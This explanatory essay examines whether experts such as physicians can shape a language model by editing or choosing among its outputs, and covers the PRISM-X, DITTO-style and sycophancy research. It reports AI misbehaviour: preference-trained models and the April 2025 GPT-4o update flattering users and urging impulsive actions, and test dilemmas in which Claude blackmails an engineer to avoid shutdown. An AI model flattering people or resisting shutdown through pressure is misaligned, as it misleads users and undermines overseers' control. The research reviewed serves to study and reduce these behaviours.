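Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practices and to what patients expected. Choosing among outputs is unlikely to supply these details, because a model that doesn't know how a particular clinic schedules its check-ups can't offer the right schedule, however many replies it writes. The doctors sometimes trusted the drafts too readily, so an expert who leaves a sentence unedited doesn't always approve of it.

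*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers can use one edit. Besides using the finished reply as a demonstration, they can pair it with the draft and mark the reply as preferred. This is safer if the physician fixed only the worst problems, because the pair implies only that the reply is better than the draft, not that it is good. Developers can also use the amount of editing as a penalty, so that the model learns to write drafts that need fewer changes.

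The team proved that the different ways of using the edits have different strengths, depending on the user, the data and the model. They therefore trained several models and used software that gradually shifted towards the one whose drafts needed the least editing. In tests with simulated users, this worked better than any single way of using the edits. In medicine, however, the amount of editing can be a misleading penalty, because correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg deletes one character, while making a greeting friendlier may change a whole sentence.

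Training on edits can also teach a model to invent details. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) trained three small open models on raw simulated clinician edits to summaries of hospital stays, and the models wrote summaries that were less faithful to the patients' notes. A likely reason is that clinicians add facts they know from elsewhere, and a model without access to those facts learns to make up its own. Filtering the edits before training largely avoided the problem.

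### A demonstration first, then choices

Experts can also combine demonstrations and choices from the start. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), describes the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation of teaching by choosing. A demonstration contains much more, but may be clumsy and may not cover every situation. Bıyık and colleagues therefore use a demonstration to get a rough idea of what a person wants, then use choices to settle the details.

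In their simulations, one demonstration followed by ten choices worked as well as 30 choices alone for a driving task, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for moving a robot arm. The team also proved that the demonstration should come first. The software uses the data it already has to select each comparison, so an early demonstration improves all the later comparisons. In simulations, the order made a consistent but small difference.

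For the robot arm, which is hard to steer well, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one, because they caused the software to assign too high a probability to a wrong goal. Examples written in a rush could have the same effect, even if the expert normally writes well.

The team then tested the combination on 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. Each trained a real robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 choices. The researchers set the goal, which was to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Participants thought the robot did the task better after the combined training and preferred that method, but they didn't find it significantly easier. Several complained that they had to wait about 45 seconds for each new comparison.

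That version of the software also asked some questions that people found hard to answer. An extreme example would be whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The answer would split the possibilities neatly, but the difference means nothing to a passenger. When the team selected questions by expected information gain, allowing for the mistakes people make when two options are close, participants found the questions significantly easier.

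Our physician could do something similar by carefully correcting a few drafts, having someone fine-tune the model on them, and then choosing among the fine-tuned model's replies. Robot tasks with a few known features are much simpler than patient messages, so this may save a different amount of effort. But the DITTO experiment also favours starting with demonstrations, since choices helped more once the model had learned from them.

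Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop asking. The software stops when even the best remaining question would yield too little information to justify the resources it uses, such as the expert's time. Someone has to decide how much information justifies 30 seconds of a physician's time. The software also estimates a question's value using only the features already in its model, so it might stop while the kidney specialist still has useful information to add.

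## Whether the trained model does what the chooser wanted

After choosing among outputs, a physician still has to check whether training produced the model they wanted. One way is to show the physician replies from the trained model and from other models, without saying which is which. PRISM-X did this with people whose own ratings had been used to train one of the models.

### One person's ratings and everyone's ratings

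In 2023, 1,500 people had rated answers from 21 chatbots, giving about 46 ratings each on average. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues invited them back, and the 530 who returned compared four models:

- The untuned model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on everyone's ratings.
- The personal model had the same kind of training, but the software also told it whose rating each one was.
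- The profile model had no extra training. Its prompt contained a written profile of the participant. For some participants this held only facts such as age and employment, and for others it included a summary that GPT-4o had written from their earlier ratings, conversations and stated wishes.

The personal model works by giving each person a code, which is a short string of learned numbers that the software puts in front of the prompt. Training adjusts the codes and the model together to reduce this quantity:

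Loss = α × (DPO loss with the person's own code) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic code)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the personal codes get. Both terms train one shared model, so the personal model learned from everybody's ratings too. Comparing the personal and pooled models therefore measures the benefit of identifying who gave each rating.

| Model | Picked after one reply | Odds of a pick, relative to untuned | Rating after a conversation, relative to untuned (out of 100) |
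|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Profile | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 |

People clearly preferred the models trained on ratings, but about two-thirds of the improvement in first picks (6.5 of 9.8 points) came from the pooled ratings. If the same odds held when people chose between only the personal and pooled models, they would pick the one tuned to them about 53% of the time. The difference between these two models was on the edge of statistical significance in first picks, and it was not significant in the rankings people gave after talking to the models.

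The proposal is that a particular person can specify a model's behaviour by choosing among its outputs. If knowing which ratings came from that person improves the result by only three points over using everyone's ratings, choosing has mostly produced a model that people in general like. Such a model is useful, but a physician could get it without making any choices.

The small gap has several possible explanations, some of which would not apply to a domain expert. The participants may have wanted similar things from a chatbot. Forty-six ratings may also be too few for a model to learn what is distinctive about someone. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model may already have been partly personal. For example, people who ask about religion may share preferences about such answers, so a model can learn what they like from the topic alone.

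The two-year gap is probably not the main reason, since 92% of participants agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. The personal codes also seem to have captured something real. When the team adjusted for reply length, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the untuned one on every measure, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

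A better test would have included a model with someone else's code. If people liked that model as much as the one with their own code, the codes would not be specifying anything. The equivalent for a group practice is to have a physician compare a model trained on their own choices with one trained on a colleague's.

The participants in PRISM-X were laypeople who chose among replies in conversations about their values, controversial subjects, their emotional wellbeing or anything else they liked. The study therefore can't show whether personal choices would add more when the chooser is a domain expert. They might, because a kidney specialist's standard for replies about painkillers may differ from the average person's much more than one chatbot user's taste differs from another's.

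It also provides little evidence on whether choosing works better than writing instructions. The profiles were not instructions that participants had tested and revised, and some contained nothing about what the person wanted. On average, participants rated the fuller profiles 59 out of 100, the bare facts 52 and the personal model 65. The models were small, and the team had not optimised the prompts. Reply length also made a large difference, and the profile model wrote the shortest replies.

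### Longer, more flattering and friendlier

First replies from the two tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 from the untuned model and 262 from the profile model. The tuned models wrote more even though the chatbots in the 2023 study had instructions to stay under 50 words. The odds that a participant would pick a reply rose by 57% with each additional 100 characters.

Reply length could account for much of the result. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being picked by 1.57. The tuned models' replies were 49 characters longer than the untuned model's, so length alone could have raised their odds by a factor of 1.25 (1.57^0.49). The observed factors were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personal one. The profile model's replies were 44 characters shorter, which implies a factor of 0.82, close to the observed 0.80. These estimates exaggerate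 the role of length if people picked longer replies because the extra content was useful.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies on four traits, from 1 to 10. They then estimated how each trait affected people's ratings, holding length and the other traits constant. Multiplying the change in a trait by its effect on ratings gives a rough idea of how much each one contributed:

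| Trait | Change after tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Contribution to the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Acting as a friend instead of a tool | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | no clear effect | about 0 |

Training on people's ratings therefore made the models more specific, which most users would endorse. It also made them more flattering and friendly, and those two traits together contributed almost as much as specificity. The participants did not ask for flattery, but it became more common because they tended to rate flattering replies slightly higher, and training reinforces whatever people reward.

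A physician choosing among drafts may find flattery easier to resist because it is aimed at the patient. But the physician might prefer a draft that agrees with an anxious patient because it sounds kind, and the model could then learn to agree with patients who are wrong about their treatment.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

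The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Thumbs-up data differ from a domain expert's choices among outputs, because each thumbs-up judges a single reply and the ratings come from millions of ordinary users. The way the update passed its tests is more relevant. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version also liked it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers,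 who talk to each new model at length before release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

The user test could not have caught the problem, because it rewarded the same thing as the training. If people pick flattering replies during training, they will pick them again during testing, so the model will seem to have succeeded. Our physician's practice would have the same difficulty if it checked a model only by asking the physician to choose again. The testers who noticed something wrong were asking whether the model behaved as it should, rather than choosing between replies.

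### Whether domain experts are swayed less

The evidence doesn't settle whether expertise protects people from being swayed by length and style. Length seemed to influence both the clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, but neither study had lay people judge the same material.

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, infertility specialists picked the best of two models' outputs and the treatment plan from the patient's chart, without knowing which was which. They chose the output of a model trained on demonstrations 51.2% of the time, that of a model trained by reinforcement learning 26.2%, and the charted plan 22.6%. The paper warns that the first model's decisions were not necessarily better than the physicians', since the neat structure and completeness of its outputs may have influenced the choice. Busy physicians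 write charts for colleagues, without expecting them to be compared with other plans. The evaluators also differed a good deal, with one preferring the first model to the second in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%.

Experts may have a clearer advantage in spotting vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of preference models (also called reward models). The researchers used workers from an online panel for length, structure, jargon and flattery, but not for vagueness, because judging it often required knowledge of the subject. In one example, the human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the preference model picked one that listed broad, superficial points. A lay chooser might make the same mistake, since a vague answer reads smoothly and contains little that looks wrong.

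Researchers could test this directly at little cost. They could take replies to patients, pad half of them with harmless extra sentences, and have physicians and lay people choose between the same pairs. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that the padding sways experts too, and to check for it.

### Behaviour on new kinds of case

The physician's choices cover a few hundred messages at most, and the model will have to answer thousands of others. In PRISM-X, people preferred the tuned models by about as much on emotional wellbeing as on other subjects, even though nobody in the 2023 study had been asked to talk about it. This is encouraging, but one would expect general habits such as writing more to carry over to a new subject, and a rule about when to ask for blood tests might not.

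Because choices come without reasons, they usually fit more than one rule. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained models on documents that described different values, then fine-tuned all of them on identical data about preferences between cheeses. On new subjects, such as art and transportation, each model followed the values in its own documents. The fine-tuning data therefore could not alone have determined how the models behaved on those subjects.

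Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that responses emphasising environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win in Community Alignment, the five-country data set from the work on varied candidates. Sustainability wasn't relevant to what the choosers had asked, and they probably had nothing against it, since most were politically in the centre or on the left. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject, even when somebody asks about it.

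*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about testing. It describes tests that put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with almost three times as much of this material.

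Training on cases like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing most of them.

Another data set, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, was much less like the test. Training on it produced the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles better, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

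Claude wrote these training materials, so no person specified anything by choosing, but the results still bear on the proposal. The explanations helped more than the behaviour alone, and a recorded choice contains no explanation. The team also tried selecting the transcripts with a preference model, which worked even worse than selecting the ones in which the AI behaved well. They think the preference model was probably unreliable in this unfamiliar situation. Most of Claude's earlier training in good behaviour had come from ordinary chat and had not prepared it well for tasks in which it acts with software tools.

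A medical practice that trains a model on choices about allergies and colds should also test it on other kinds of message, such as one about chest pain, a request for a sick note, or a parent writing about a child. Good results on more allergy messages would show only that the model had learned to handle allergy messages.

### Blind comparison on held-out messages

The simplest check requires no machine-learning skill from the physician, though someone else has to run the models. Before choosing any outputs, the physician sets aside some messages, including unusual ones. After training, the original and trained models both answer these messages. Software shows each pair of replies in random order without labels, and the physician picks the one they prefer.

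The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the difference. For a win rate to stand out from coin-tossing at the usual 5% level, the physician needs roughly this many comparisons:

n = 0.96 / (win rate − 0.5)²

| Share of comparisons the new model wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 24 |
| 60% | about 96 |
| 53% | about 1,070 |

At 30 seconds each, 96 comparisons take 48 minutes. Detecting a difference as small as the one between the personal and pooled models in PRISM-X would take almost nine hours. A single physician can therefore detect a large improvement from training but not a small one.

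The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. If it beats the untuned model, training improved it, but the improvement may come only from longer replies. Comparing only replies of similar length limits that effect. The new model has to beat one trained on other people's choices to show that the physician's choices specified something, and the untuned model with good written instructions to show that choosing was worth the effort. The physician should also read some of the new replies individually and decide whether each is fit to send.

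Letting an AI model do the comparing would save time. Kirk and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could stand in for each participant, using the person's profile. When it read the same conversations as the participants, its rankings put the four models in the same overall order of popularity, except that it swapped the top two. But it identified the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the participants' own ratings.

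The order of the models also affected GPT-4o's rankings. When it held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%. Newer models may simulate people better, but an AI judge has to be right about this particular physician, which good average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

AI judges can also be biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small study of 30 pairs of answers in which one answer used more formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of five AI judges chose the more formatted answer more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. A practice that relied on such a judge might conclude that its model had improved when the model had only learned to use more formatting.

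### Putting the choices into words

Blind comparison shows which model the physician prefers but not why. Several tools are meant to describe in plain language what a set of choices rewards, so that the physician can notice an unwanted lesson such as "prefer the longer reply".

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce the recorded choices. Their method works as follows:

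1. A language model reads each pair and the choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the recorded pairs, and the software counts how often it points to the chosen answer.
4. The software drops principles that rarely apply or that don't help, and keeps the best few.

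The testing in the third step is necessary because a language model can always generate a plausible reason for a choice, and many of those reasons are wrong. Without the testing, the principles did no better than guessing in the experiments where the choices went against the model's own preferences.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human annotators' choices, drawing the principles from 65 pairs and testing them on 65 others. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices without any principles, which left little room to improve, so the team reversed every choice. GPT-4o alone then matched 27% of the choices, and with the principles it matched 66%. The principles therefore helped on pairs they had not been drawn from, but GPT-4o still got about a third of the choices wrong, even though a consistent reversal should be one of the easier standards to describe.

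The method also produced principles for two users of a public chatbot comparison site from only 9 and 12 choices. Each user's principles fitted their own choices better than the other user's choices. The team had too few choices to hold any back for testing, so the better fit may be partly due to chance.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* starts from the responses instead of from guesses about why people chose them. Software converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. From the results, a small neural network learns 32 common kinds of difference, about four of which are present in a typical pair. A language model describes each kind in words, for example "uses emojis", based on pairs where it is especially strong. A statistical model then estimates how much each difference changes a response's chance of being chosen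 when the two responses are equally long.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven large data sets, mostly of choices by lay people. Predicting choices from the descriptions achieved about 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what a model could learn from the choices. In the Community Alignment data set, at least one of the four differences present in a pair of outputs matched the person's written explanation of their choice 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four differences that were not present. Three machine-learning researchers rated 41 of 47 descriptions helpful and all 47 understandable. No domain expert has checked whether the descriptions would make sense in their field.

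Movva and colleagues' method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* did. A later method, from *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), splits a reward model into specialised parts and describes what each part responds to. In that paper's comparison, it did better than Movva and colleagues' method on all three measures.

A good description of what people's choices favour can show which choices to correct. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, people were 31 percentage points less likely to choose a response that refused a request, and many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where this difference was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and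 its other abilities did not decline. A physician who read "prefers replies that agree with the patient" could have someone correct the pairs responsible in the same way.

A physician with 300 choices has far less data than these studies used. As in reward factorisation, the software may have to take the differences from other people's data and estimate only how much weight this physician gives each one. Movva and colleagues did this for a single difference, paragraphs versus bulleted lists, with up to 16 conversations per person, and their predictions improved only slightly.

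All these tools describe the choices, but the trained model may have learned something else from them. The first part of Movva and colleagues' method needs only pairs of responses, not choices between them, so someone could pair the old and new models' replies to each message and run it on those. It would produce a list of what training changed, such as longer greetings or fewer questions, and the physician could then say which changes they had wanted.

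### When people approve a description that is wrong

Asking the chooser to correct the description seems a natural next step. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 899 lay people from an online panel. About half chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and the rest chose which of two films to watch. A language model had identified ten considerations for the dilemmas, such as privacy, and ten for the films, such as emotional depth.

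Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices. After each choice, a second group reviewed three conclusions drawn by the software and kept or deleted each one. A third group could instead regrade each conclusion on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The software used the choices and any corrections to predict choices it had not seen.

Even without corrections, limiting the software to the ten considerations made its predictions more accurate by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten arbitrary combinations of features. This suggests that knowing which differences people might plausibly care about makes each choice more informative. The corrections had a less consistent effect:

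| How people corrected the conclusions | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films | Preference for the corrected summary, dilemmas | Preference for the corrected summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | no improvement | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Regrade on five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

People compared two summaries of their tastes, one that used their corrections and one that did not, without being told which was which. The last two columns show how strongly they preferred one to the other, where a positive number means they preferred the corrected summary. They preferred it in every case, including the one where their corrections had not improved the predictions, and by a wide margin for films.

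A physician may agree with the description "you prefer replies that ask questions before giving advice" because it sounds like them, or like the person they want to be. Their agreement therefore does not confirm that the description is true of their choices. It can still be a good reason to change the model, since the description may be closer to what they want than their hurried choices were. But to learn what the choices taught the model, someone should use the description to predict choices that the physician has already made and the software has not seen, and count how many predictions are right.
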